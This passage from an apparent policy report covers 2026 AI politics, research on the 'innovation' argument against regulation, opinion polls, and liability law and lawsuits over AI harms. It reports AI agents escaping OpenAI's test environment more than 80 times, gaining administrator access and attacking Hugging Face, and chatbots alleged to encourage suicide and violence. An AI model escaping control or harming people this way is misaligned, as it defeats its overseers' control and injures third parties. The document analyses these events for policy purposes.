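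Its advertisements often had little to do with AI law. One attacked Bores over his former employer Palantir, a data company that works for US immigration enforcement. That was presumably more likely to turn Democratic voters against him than his having written a safety bill. An allied group, Build American AI, advertised for a national standard, but voters who saw only the Palantir advertisement learned nothing about preemption, so the election result can't show what they thought of it.

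The network's largest expenditure in a competitive race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost in November to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. AI was thus an issue in some campaigns, but the issue was what companies build near people's homes rather than which government writes safety rules.

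Most Republicans supported by either network lost, and AI was probably not the main reason. Zimmermann (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections*, interprets the results as a rejection of Trump's agenda, which the war with Iran and rising costs had weakened.

Counting wins would be misleading because super PACs can choose races their candidates are likely to win. The writer Molly White examined earlier primaries for 88 seats where AI or cryptocurrency super PACs had spent money in *Election results*. The spenders got the result they wanted in 80 (91%), but only 72% of the money went to the winning side, which suggests they did worse in the expensive contests. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

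### Congress at the end of 2026

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state AI laws to survive but thinks the change in control could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. The FRONTIER Act is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and will lapse when the new Congress meets unless both chambers pass it first.

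Maria Cantwell, who is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own framework for frontier AI in the autumn. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response from the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) accepted that a federal framework could help both consumers and industry. But he insisted that it override state law, because a patchwork of rules had proved costly and confusing for other digital technologies. His willingness to consider federal duties is a real change from a year and a half earlier, when the industry's allies offered nothing in exchange for preemption.

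Any new law also needs Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. After the election, Londono (2026) argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto should push Democrats towards light rules. The threat also gives the companies a problem, because the states will keep legislating if Congress passes nothing, as Connecticut did in 2026 with a law on AI-related layoffs.

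In late November, CCIA, a technology trade association, was still asking for a single rulebook while Congress considered a federal floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A floor is a national minimum that states may exceed. If Congress gave companies 15 days to report a serious incident, Illinois could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor, but not under a single rulebook.

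## How common the argument is and whether it changes minds

Politicians or companies used the innovation argument in every dispute described so far. Researchers have studied how common it is and whether it changes anyone's mind. Their results are easy to misread because an argument can be common without persuading anyone, and it can change what people discuss without changing what they believe.

Suppose lobbyists tell a senator at ten meetings that a testing rule would slow invention. The number of meetings measures how often they use the argument, but not whether it persuades her, since she could change her mind after one meeting or remain unmoved after ten. If she turns against the rule after the meetings, the argument may have persuaded her. If it leads her to use her five minutes at a hearing to ask what the rule would cost start-ups, it has displaced her other questions. This can happen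 even if she isn't persuaded, because she might ask only to show that the cost is small.

### A count of 100 news articles

*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct count. Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. The researchers listed 27 ways this can happen, such as lobbying, disregarding existing laws and playing down risks, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. In 49 of the articles, they also found arguments used to justify such conduct, and the most common was that regulation stifles innovation.

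The table converts some of their percentages into numbers of articles. An article can appear in more than one row.

| Justification | 25 articles the researchers had collected | 75 Reuters articles | All 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation stifles innovation | 6 (24%) | 10 (13%) | 16 |
| Red tape | 7 (28%) | 8 (11%) | 15 |
| Competitiveness | 6 (24%) | 6 (8%) | 12 |
| Inconsistent rules | 3 (12%) | 4 (5%) | 7 |

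The first column is a poor guide to the news in general, because the researchers took those 25 articles from a collection they had built up for their own discussions of capture. They chose the Reuters articles more systematically, from coverage of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and of the final negotiations over the EU AI Act. The 13% is the better estimate, though it covers only one news agency at times when regulation was already in the news. With only 75 Reuters articles, sampling error alone means the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 23%. The innovation justification appears in one more article than red tape overall, but in one fewer in the hand-picked set.

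In another respect, 16% is too low, because Birhane and colleagues counted complaints about compliance costs and warnings about foreign rivals separately, although both are part of the innovation argument. The share of articles containing some version of the argument must lie between 16% and 49%.

Two researchers read each article independently. Before they compared notes, the forms of influence they identified matched completely in 21 articles, partly in 44, and not at all in 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped any label that one of them thought the evidence did not support. The low initial agreement makes the figure of 249 uncertain. It is less informative about the 16%, because the readers described the justifications in their own words and the team sorted those descriptions into groups later.

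A bigger limitation is that the readers recorded only arguments that served to justify capture. They did not count how many articles quoted someone warning about danger, so the study cannot show that the innovation argument is more common than the case for safety rules. They also counted an executive who was right that a rule would slow invention the same as one who was bluffing. The paper describes itself as descriptive and does not claim that any argument affected a regulation. It still concludes that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, which is more than a count of 100 articles can support.

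### Interviews about how companies set the agenda

News articles do not cover what companies tell officials in private. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts, including a congressional staffer, academics and people at think tanks. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of industry influence in 15 of the interviews, more than any other channel. Advocacy, such as private meetings and social events, came second with 13.

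Wei and colleagues cite only two of these 15 experts for the practice of setting safety against innovation: an executive at an American advocacy group and an employee of a European think tank. Other experts described different ways of steering a debate. An AI ethics researcher said that companies keep attention on generated text and images and away from police and military uses. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", where they know more than their opponents.

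The interviewer also showed the experts a list of possible channels before asking them to say which mattered, and this probably made each channel easier to name. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had. Like Leach's study of Senate hearings, the interviews show which arguments people make but not how often they make them.

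### What businesses tell federal agencies

One theory of capture is that companies overwhelm officials with technical information that nobody else can match. If they do, this might show in the comments people send when a federal agency proposes a rule or asks for advice. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets, the public files agencies keep on such proposals and requests. After removing duplicates, comments shorter than two pages and some others, they had 2,664 left. They used a language model to find every source the commenters cited.

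A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. In comments of the same length, trade associations cited 1.7 times as many, and government bodies, civil-society groups and universities cited 2.2 to 2.4 times as many. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did.

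Businesses were not unusual in citing their own work either. Thirty-eight organisations made more than half of these self-citations; 13 were civil-society groups and 10 were businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone do not give industry control over the evidence that regulators see. They add that companies' thin sourcing conflicts with their calls for "evidence-based policymaking".

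But citations are an imperfect measure of information. A developer that describes its unpublished safety tests may give an agency information that no university could, without citing anything. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. The study did not measure what regulators did with the comments, and many of the dockets have not led to a rule. The paper reviews earlier research on other federal rules, which found that businesses had more influence than other commenters over the final text.

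Companies also reach officials through lobbyists. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. The study of comments also didn't sort the comments by argument, so its data don't distinguish a business that warned about lost innovation from one that asked for a clearer definition.

### An experiment on 7,300 state legislators

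To learn whether an argument works, researchers need to compare people who receive it with similar people who don't. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment that did this. In late 2021, the researchers worked with a think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Each received one of six messages, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar on AI.

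Some messages told a story, others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and a control message only described the think tank. The researchers also varied the subject. Some messages were about economics and international competition, such as US-China rivalry. Others were about social and ethical effects, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. They then recorded who clicked on the material and who registered for or attended the webinar.

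Stories increased engagement by 30% over the control message. If 10% of legislators would have responded to the control message, for example, about 13% would have responded to a story. Expert information worked about as well. Economic messages did not attract more interest than ethical ones among legislators in either party.

The messages covered the main ways people present AI policy in the United States. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) identifies the economic, geopolitical and ethical frames as especially prominent. If legislators were more interested in competitiveness than in harm, the experiment should have shown it.

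Random assignment makes this good evidence about what catches a legislator's attention, but a click doesn't show that the legislator's opinion or vote changed. The messages also concerned AI in general, not whether a particular bill would slow invention. The experiment took place a year before ChatGPT came out. Schiff and Schiff found more engagement in states that had not yet legislated on AI, so the same emails might have less effect now that many states have.

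Each kind of message also had a similar chance of reaching a legislator, which is rarely true in politics. If a legislator finds a story about China and a story about a wrongful arrest equally interesting, but hears the first from twenty lobbyists and the second from one campaigner, the first will probably take up more of her time. The innovation argument could dominate an agenda through repetition, even if it is no more persuasive than other arguments. This is an inference from the two studies, neither of which tested it.

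### Messages tested on the public

Voters seem able to accept the innovation argument and still support regulation. CISSM (2025), a research centre at the University of Maryland, found that Americans were receptive to the claim that regulation may harm innovation. But majorities in both parties favoured all five AI regulation proposals it asked about, which Congress was considering.

Warnings about China may have more effect. An older poll by America's New Majority Project found that the prospect of China leading the world in AI could soften support for restrictions. But 66% of Americans still preferred policies that limit rapid development, including 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats.

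The case for safety rules can also fail to persuade. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes two rounds of dial tests, in which people turn a dial to rate a message as they listen. In the first round, the message cited three heads of AI companies, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who had warned of catastrophic risk. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which it said had a "sizable persuasive effect".

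An actual event may persuade people better than an expert's prediction, which would give safety advocates an advantage after each serious incident. But the full extent of the attack was becoming public as the firm rewrote its script between the rounds, so some of the change could have come from the news rather than the new script.

The largest recent study of public preferences is Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, whether the rules would be national or international, and whether their purpose was to strengthen "people's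 safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".

People chose the safety proposals more often than the innovation proposals by 12 percentage points, or about 56% to 44%. This understates the preference, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose. When the purposes differed, these figures imply that people chose safety about 60% of the time. The purpose mattered about four times as much as who wrote the rules or whether they were international. The United States had one of the strongest preferences for safety, while the preference was weak in India and too small to distinguish from chance in China.

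Lundgren and Tallberg present this as a choice between innovation and safety, but it does not quite test the innovation argument. Both options were regulations, one of them designed to promote innovation, whereas the innovation argument opposes regulation on the grounds that it slows innovation. Everyone also read about AI's benefits and risks before choosing, so the study measures what people prefer after hearing both sides and cannot show how hearing only one would change their preference.

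### Polls on speed and safety

Pollsters have put the trade-off more bluntly. Gallup did so in a 2025 poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness. Balara (2025) reported a Fox News poll that mentioned China. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported another that mentioned innovation. The table keeps as much of the published wording as possible.

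| Survey | Cautious option | Option for speed or innovation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety and security rules, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" | Move as fast as possible, "even if it means reducing rules for AI safety and data security" | 80% to 9%, with 11% unsure |
| Fox News, December 2025, from Balara | A "careful approach" to manage potential risks to the United States | Rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China" | About 8 in 10 to 2 in 10 |
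| Fox News, May 2026, from Balara | "Protecting public interests" | "Promoting innovation" | 80% to 19% |

Gallup's wording is the fairest of the three because it gives a drawback for each option. Most Democrats (88%) and Republicans (79%) supported keeping the rules. But the question was about safety rules in general, and someone who wants those might still oppose a particular audit requirement or compute threshold. The next survey in the series, from June 2026, found that Americans had become less optimistic about AI's effects on the economy, productivity and jobs. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), an overview of that survey, gives no new figure for the trade-off question.

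The May 2026 question is more recent but less informative, because Adam Thierer and others who make the innovation argument believe that innovation is in the public interest. A voter who agrees with them could reasonably choose either option. In the poll, two-thirds of voters under 30 put the public interest first, compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over.

Mentioning China does not seem to reverse the result. Only about two in ten voters chose speed in the December poll, even though the question gave staying ahead of China as the reason to do so. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most registered voters wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters.

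In a newer poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, Americans rated the importance of each goal separately. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same about promoting innovation. These ratings show which goals people care about most, but not how much of one they would give up for another.

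These polls all suggest that the innovation argument has not persuaded most Americans. They can't show that it has had no effect, because nobody knows what the figures would have been if people had not spent years hearing it. The totals in the table are similar, but each poll asked a different question, so they don't show that opinion has been stable.

### Why a large majority may not decide a vote

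Legislators may find the innovation argument more convincing than voters do. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with a high level of education, a high income and a managerial or professional job had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than other people. Many legislators fit that description, but the survey did not study legislators as a group.

A broad majority for safety also leaves many legislative choices open. Balara reports that in the May 2026 Fox News poll, 51% of voters wanted the federal government to have a great deal of responsibility for AI, while 54% wanted the same of the technology industry and 39% of state governments. A senator could cite the 80% who put the public interest first when arguing either for or against a ban on state AI laws. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either party is better at handling AI, so politicians may also see little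 risk in ignoring that majority.

Campaign strategists do not seem to have relied on the innovation argument to win votes. The super PAC network Leading the Future, for example, attacked Alex Bores over immigration enforcement instead. The argument may matter more in legislative committees, where it can affect a bill without persuading the public.

None of these studies measured whether the argument displaced other questions. Birhane and colleagues recorded which arguments appeared in an article, but not which questions it would otherwise have covered. Schiff and Schiff's experiment came closest because it measured attention. But each legislator received only one message, so none had to choose between a story about China and one about facial recognition, as a member with five minutes at a hearing might.

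An experiment could test whether the argument displaces safety questions. Researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of a group of legislators that a safety bill would slow innovation, then give each legislator in the group ten minutes to question an expert about the bill. If the half who heard the argument asked fewer questions about safety, the argument would have displaced some of them, even if both halves later voted the same way. Without such a test, the evidence for displacement has to come from individual cases, such as the 2024 letter in which Colorado's leaders promised to replace proactive disclosure with investigations after the fact.

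The wording of the polls shows how hard it is to discuss AI policy without adopting the innovation argument's terms. When pollsters ask how much speed people would give up for safety, they assume that safety rules slow development, even if most respondents then choose safety. Pollsters could instead ask who should pay when an AI system injures someone.

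## Liability: who pays for harm

Courts already decide who pays for harm caused by cars, drugs and ladders. They normally do so after the harm has happened, so a lawsuit starts with a particular injured person. The court asks who was harmed, who caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and what precaution would have been reasonable. It can decide these things without first asking how much a rule would slow the industry.

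Liability also appeals to many people who make the innovation argument, because it lets companies release products without prior approval. Adam Thierer's case for light regulation relies on courts to deal with harm afterwards. Both sides therefore need to know whether courts can handle the harm AI causes.

### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

A company is negligent if it harms someone by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it must pay for harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective products, meaning those with manufacturing mistakes, unsafe designs or inadequate warnings. To decide whether a design is unsafe, courts often compare it with a safer alternative, which is much like asking whether the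 manufacturer took reasonable care.

The American judge Learned Hand put reasonable care into a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose and sank. A precaution is due when its cost (B, for burden) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the loss (L):

B < P × L

The next table uses invented numbers for two tests of AI agents' hacking skills. For each test, the company running it could disconnect its computers from the internet for $500,000. Agents that escaped from the first test might break into another company, and those that escaped from the second might shut down hospitals across a region. The company running the tests has $1 billion to pay claims.

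| | Break-in | Hospital shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the precaution (B) | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Chance of harm that it removes (P) | 2% | 0.01% |
| Loss if the harm happens (L) | $50 million | $20 billion |
| Expected loss (P × L) | $1 million | $2 million |
| Is the precaution due? | Yes | Yes |
| Most that the company could pay | $50 million | $1 billion |
| Expected payment without the precaution | $1 million | $100,000 |
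| Does the precaution save the company money? | Yes | No |

The formula requires the precaution in both tests, but a company that cared only about money would skip it in the second because it can't pay out more than it has. Such a company could also skip the precaution when the harm is smaller if victims don't sue. If victims trace only one break-in in four to the company, its expected payment for the first test falls to $250,000, half the cost of the precaution.

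Strict liability gives the company the same reason to disconnect its computers. It differs from negligence in who pays for the harm that reasonable care does not prevent. Suppose a disconnected test still carries an expected loss of $100,000 because staff sometimes move files out by hand. The victims bear that loss under negligence, but the company bears it under strict liability and so will cancel any test worth less than $100,000 to it. This gives the innovation argument some support, because a developer that pays for all the harm it does to others but receives only part of the benefit it creates for them may cancel tests that society would want.

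### Shavell's comparison with regulation

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation, meaning rules a government sets before anyone gets hurt. He thought the choice between them depended on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. The table applies his four considerations to three kinds of AI harm.

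| | Chatbot encourages a teenager's suicide | Software rejects older job applicants | AI helps cause a disaster with mass casualties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who knows the risk? | The company, which holds the conversations | The developer or employer, if either checks | Possibly nobody |
| Can the injurer pay? | Usually | Usually | No |
| Will victims sue? | Often, if the family finds the conversations | Rarely, since one refusal does not reveal the pattern | Only if they can trace the cause |
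| What does each system cost? | Courts hear only the cases that go wrong | Many small claims could cost more than routine checks | Inspecting a few developers costs little beside the harm |

Liability suits the chatbot case best. For biased hiring, the main obstacle is that victims can't see what happened to them, so Colorado's legislators first wanted companies to look for discrimination themselves. For a catastrophe, liability fails by nearly every criterion. Shavell concluded that societies often need both liability and regulation, and liability's weakness in catastrophes is an argument for adding duties that apply before release, as SB 1047 would have done.

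In 2024, Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed that courts award extra damages after small accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose there are 200 small accidents for every disaster, and the company could not pay $19 billion of the disaster's cost. Spreading that amount over the small accidents adds $95 million to the damages for each one, which a company with $1 billion can afford. The company then has a financial reason to prevent a disaster it could not fully pay for. But a court would have to estimate how likely the disaster was, and the method fails if the first serious accident is the disaster itself.

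### Europe kept one directive and dropped the other

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue over carelessness. A directive sets results that each EU country must achieve through its own laws. This one addressed the difficulty of proving such claims, which Herbosch explains. Developers let an AI system find statistical patterns instead of programming its reasoning step by step, so its output is often unpredictable and may be impossible to explain. A person hurt by that output may be unable to prove that a developer's carelessness caused it, even if they know the developer was careless.

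The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI. If a claimant showed that a company had breached its duty of care and that the system's output had caused the damage, a court could in many cases have presumed that the breach led to the output, and the company would then have had to disprove it.

The Commission announced the proposal's withdrawal in February 2025, the week of JD Vance's Paris speech, and said it foresaw no agreement. Opponents had argued that the AI Act and a new law on defective products made the directive unnecessary, a version of the claim that existing law is enough. Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering the proposal through the European Parliament, objected that the withdrawal would benefit only the largest technology companies. The timing suggests that concern about competitiveness played a part, but the negotiations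 had already stalled.

The EU's revised law on defective products, the Product Liability Directive, survived, and member countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it. It covers products that companies put on the market after that date, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person must show a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. Damage includes medically recognised psychological injury, so the law could apply to some harm from chatbots.

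Only individuals can claim under the surviving directive, so it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position. It also doesn't cover discrimination. A woman whose job application was rejected by biased software could have used the withdrawn directive's rules on evidence, but the surviving directive gives her no replacement for them. She still has discrimination law and, eventually, the AI Act's postponed duties on hiring software, but the question of how she could prove what the software did was dropped.

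### The AI LEAD Act, SB 813 and certified developers

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would declare AI systems to be products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers over unsafe designs and inadequate warnings. A company that uses an AI system would also be liable if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. Developers could not use their terms of service to avoid liability. The sponsors also used the innovation argument, giving the bill a full name that begins "Aligning Incentives for Leadership" and so presenting liability partly as a way to lead in AI.

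Other legislators proposed a safe harbour, which would protect developers from lawsuits if they met a stated standard. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act, in which "RI" stands for "Responsible Innovation". It would have made developers who published certain information about a model immune from many claims over errors that a doctor or lawyer made while using it.

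State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's SB 813 in early 2025. In the bill's original form, the attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product later caused harm, its developer would have had a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes the fullest case for such an exchange. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a group that supported SB 813. He doubts that a traditional regulator could adapt quickly enough and wants several private regulators to compete on cost and method under government supervision. Developers would join voluntarily and meet a higher standard of care than the law normally requires. In return, injured people could not sue them over what customers did with their models. Civil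 rights and consumer protection law would still apply.

Ball proposes that these bodies examine the whole company rather than each model. He notes that developers change their models almost weekly, and that a compute threshold that covers only the leaders today will soon cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Examining the company would also cover its research practices and the models it uses only internally, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on models still in testing.

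His safe harbour is narrower than the one in SB 813 because it covers only harm from customer misuse. It could protect a certified developer whose customer used a chatbot to plan a shooting, but not a developer whose own agents attacked another company during a test. SB 813's defence had no such limit, so it could also have covered a fault in the product.

Any safe harbour leaves some injured people without compensation, and they did not agree to that. Whether a safe harbour is worth this depends on how demanding the certifiers are, and developers have a reason to choose a lenient one, as with the auditors under Illinois's law. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this. A harder problem is that the system is voluntary. A developer gains from protection against lawsuits only if it expects to lose some, and OpenAI is arguing in court that it should not lose.

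### Is a chatbot a product?

The mother of Sewell Setzer, the 14-year-old whose death Amba Kak described to Congress, sued Character.AI and Google in federal court in Florida. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. The companies agreed to settle with Setzer's family and several others in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

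OpenAI is contesting the same point in three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product, much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. It also argues that a chatbot is not liable when criminals use factual information. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that one victim's widow has asked the court to reject a First Amendment defence.

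If OpenAI wins on these points, the claim that existing law is enough becomes much weaker. A ruling that product law does not cover chatbots would remove one of the main ways for injured people to get compensation, although they could still sue for negligence. The AI LEAD Act would settle the question by statute.

### What the company could have foreseen, and who caused the harm

OpenAI also says that it could not have known what the Florida gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Whether this defence succeeds may depend on what he typed. Courts don't usually require a defendant to have foreseen the exact injury, only the general kind, so the unpredictability of an AI system is a limited defence. A developer that can't predict a particular reply may still know that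 some users in crisis will ask for help with violence.

Causation is harder to establish. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The family's lawyers say that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that his estate sued OpenAI in federal court about three weeks after her estate sued in a California state court. Both suits present Soelberg as a victim too. A jury would have to decide how much responsibility for the deaths to assign to the chatbot and how much to Soelberg.

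In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the federal case or pause it until the state case finished, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He ruled only that the two cases did not overlap enough to justify a delay. Most rulings so far have been procedural, like this one.

When an AI agent acts without instructions for each step, a company might try to blame the agent. In August 2026, an American federal appeals court ruled out one version of that excuse. It held that, under the federal hacking law, a person does the "accessing", not the AI agent. As Techdirt points out, it is hard to work out which person. It could be the customer who set the goal, the engineer who designed the test or the executive who approved it.

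Suing over each injury separately is slow and expensive, so in February 2026 a California judge put suits against OpenAI under one coordinated proceeding, the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The proceeding covered twelve suits, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation group, announced three more suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

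### Asking a court to act before the harm

Courts can sometimes step in early. In April 2026 a woman asked a San Francisco court for protection from a former boyfriend who she said would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked and to give her lawyers his chat logs.

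That order concerned one account and one identifiable person in danger. In November a coalition of online-safety and consumer groups sought a much broader order when it sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). A judge who granted it would be acting as a licensing authority (see "Licensing: who may build and release a model"), but without the staff or the rules such an authority has for deciding when work may resume. I expect most judges would leave that decision to legislators.

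### The attorneys general and OpenAI's promises

State attorneys general can sue on behalf of the public, which partly solves Shavell's problem that some victims do not sue. Florida went first, in June 2026. Its complaint has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (interference with rights that a community shares), and seeks up to $10,000 for each violation of the state's consumer law, according to PPC Land (2026). The state also wants the court to hold Sam Altman personally liable. That could make an executive more careful, though no individual could pay for a catastrophe either.

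Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, find that all eight states mainly accuse the company of deceptively presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was harmful. Their examples include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents.

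A deception claim depends mainly on what the company told people, and only indirectly on which precautions it should have taken. It is easier to prove than a defect in a system that nobody fully understands. But it exposes a company that promises safety and fails to deliver it to more liability than a company that promises nothing. SB 53 similarly gives developers a reason to put little in their published frameworks.

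*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. The group is much smaller than the 42 who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. A year before the OpenAI suit, Republicans in Congress had used the innovation argument against state AI laws. Republican state officials evidently see less conflict between regulation and innovation when the question is who pays for a child's injury.

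### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

The attack of July 2026 first prompted a letter from a coalition of attorneys general, who told Altman that OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe posed an imminent risk of substantial harm (City & State PA, 2026). One of them, Dave Sunday of Pennsylvania, said that "innovation cannot come at the expense of public safety" (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). He was responding to the innovation argument, though OpenAI had not yet made it in this dispute.

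In his November complaint, California Attorney General Rob Bonta rejects talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This is a stronger claim than the one in the Florida shooting cases because no outsider's crime came between the company's decision and the harm. Bonta also makes the basic argument for liability, that the public should not have to "bear the cost" of protecting itself from unsafe experiments.

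Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit singled out one company over a problem every major lab had found. He said that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published technical reports and wanted safety standards for the whole industry. OpenAI had responded similarly to the eight states. A company that is sued alone has a reason to want rules that also bind its competitors.

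California can collect $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The court might instead count every misleading statement or every customer, which would produce a much larger sum. The more serious threats are a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models and having to surrender profits from the practices at issue.

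### Safety facts from the lawsuits

In the 2025 House hearings, no member asked a witness about loss of control, but Bonta's investigators, who had subpoenas, did ask about it. The table lists what his suit has added and the source for each point.

| What has come out | Whose word it rests on |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and had disclosed 27 such incidents publicly | OpenAI's admission to investigators, as the state describes it |
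| OpenAI omits or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with models | The state's allegation |
| In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | The state's allegation |
| Agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems | The state's allegation; OpenAI has acknowledged that models compromised parts of its research infrastructure |
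| OpenAI realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it | OpenAI's own account, as the state describes it |

The first row is the most useful, because a legislator who knew only the public figure would have thought the problem about a third as common as it was. Still, nobody outside the investigation knows how serious most of the 80 incidents were, and the two totals may be based on different definitions. Removing safeguards can be a sensible part of a test, since a developer needs to know what a model can do without them, but it would be negligent to do so on computers from which the model could reach the internet.

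The comparison is somewhat unfair to Congress, because its 2025 hearings took place before the attack. But congressional committees can issue subpoenas too, and the members at those hearings mostly relied on what witnesses chose to tell them. Lawsuits can also fail to bring out information. The California Department of Justice says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A case can also settle before either side has to produce its records at trial, as happened with Character.AI, and a family that needs the money has good reason to settle.

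## Licensing: who may build and release a model

Licensing requires a company to produce evidence of safety before any harm occurs, instead of paying for the harm afterwards. American senators considered licensing AI in 2023 and then dropped the idea. In 2026, an administration that had rejected licensing by name was controlling who could use two companies' newest models.

### How the United States licenses a drug

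Anyone who drafts a licensing law has to settle which systems need permission, what evidence the applicant must show, who judges it and what happens after a refusal. American drug law settles all four. Every new drug needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the process runs roughly like this:

1. The company tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA its results and a plan for human trials. It may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects.
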